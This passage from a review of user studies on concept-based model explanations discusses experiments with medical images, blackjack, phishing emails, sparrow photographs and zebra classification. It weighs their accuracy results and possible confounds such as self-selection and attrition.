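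On images where they intervened, the participants also changed far fewer concepts than Ghosh and colleagues replaced in simulation, an average of 2.5 compared with 20 chosen for their importance to the model. A doctor would have to check all 20 to achieve the same effect, including those the model already had right.

When participants left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model on 81.8% of images, more than its accuracy justified. When they changed concepts, they agreed with its original prediction on 65.6%. Furby and colleagues think changing concepts helped people judge how much to trust the model. But people are more likely to change concepts when they already doubt a prediction, which would produce the same difference in agreement.

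In the other experiment, 104 mostly non-expert participants played blackjack with advice from a model. Showing them concepts significantly improved their choice of moves compared with showing only the advice. Of the 52 who could also change concepts, only 23 did, and they weren't significantly more accurate than the others.

### Phishing emails and two kinds of sparrow

Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 705 participants after exclusions. Of these, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person saw ten items, and the CBM was wrong on two of them. The researchers assigned participants to one of four conditions, which gave the following accuracies:

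| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Class and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than no support, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. For sparrows, only the two conditions with concepts were significantly better than no support. Neither was significantly better than the predicted class alone, so the main comparison doesn't show that concepts add anything to a black-box prediction.

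Concepts helped participants with one kind of error, emails that the model misclassified. Participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right about these emails 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted class.

People were also more likely to change wrongly detected concepts than correct ones. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%, respectively. Sparrow accuracy was 88% on items where participants changed something and 79% on the others, but there was no such gain for emails.

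The strongest result for interaction comes from excluding the 30 of 86 sparrow participants who never changed a concept. Accuracy among the rest was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% among participants who saw only the predicted class (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may partly explain this, since people who chose to interact may have been more motivated. They doubt that it explains the whole result, because excluding participants who never changed a concept made no difference for emails.

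That reply is only partly convincing. Motivation may matter more in an unfamiliar task, where comparing chests and throats carefully helps, than in judging emails. The group that saw only the predicted class also still included its less motivated members, except those who failed the attention checks. Because the p-value is so close to 0.05, a small self-selection effect would be enough to make the result non-significant.

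The sparrow study also lost many participants, 209 out of 551. Most of those who failed an attention check were in the group without support. This probably left more attentive people in that group, which would make the model's help look smaller than it was. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning conditions at random after the first 400 people, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

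These explanations showed the same six concepts for every sparrow and changed only their values, so the choice of concepts wasn't instance-specific. Bogani and colleagues also chose photographs in which all six were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. This made the test fairer for the CBM, but it excluded photographs with hidden bellies or chests, where choosing concepts for each image should help most. Bogani and colleagues suggest that methods such as Schrodi and colleagues' selective model might help when a task needs more concepts than people can follow.

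### Comparing explanations for a class and for an image

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) made a more relevant comparison. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would classify each of 40 images as a zebra. One group received only basic information about the network. A second group also saw how important six concepts, such as "striped" and "horse shape", were for the zebra class, and a third saw all of this and the concepts' importance for each image as well.

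| Group | All images | Images the network got right | Images the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69% | 66% | 68% |
| Class-level importance | 65% | 66% | 68% |
| Class-level and image-level importance | 82% | 84% | 74% |

The image-level scores helped considerably, while the class-level scores alone didn't help. But people who want to find errors need the explanation most when the network is wrong, and the six-point gain on those images wasn't significant. The test included only 11 of them, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

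The scores may also have given away the prediction. In one version of the method, a concept's score is

h(a) − h(a′),

where h(a) is the network's probability for "zebra" and h(a′) is the probability after removing some of the concept from the embedding a. If the network gives "zebra" a probability of 5%, no concept can score above 0.05. Large scores therefore suggest that the network predicted "zebra", whichever concepts they belong to. In an example from the study, a cross between a zebra and a donkey that the network didn't classify as a zebra had scores of zero for all the concepts. Some of the improvement may come from reading the prediction off the size of the scores rather than from understanding the network's reasons.

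Some participants wondered whether six concepts were enough and whether scores of zero meant "not a zebra". Schrouff and colleagues think these doubts may be why the explanations helped less with the network's mistakes. A list that changes with the image could include concepts that a fixed list leaves out, but their study, like the one by Bogani and colleagues, used the same concepts throughout. To test whether choosing concepts for each image helps, researchers would need to give one group a fixed list for each class and another group an equally long list chosen for each image, then count how many of the model's errors each group finds.
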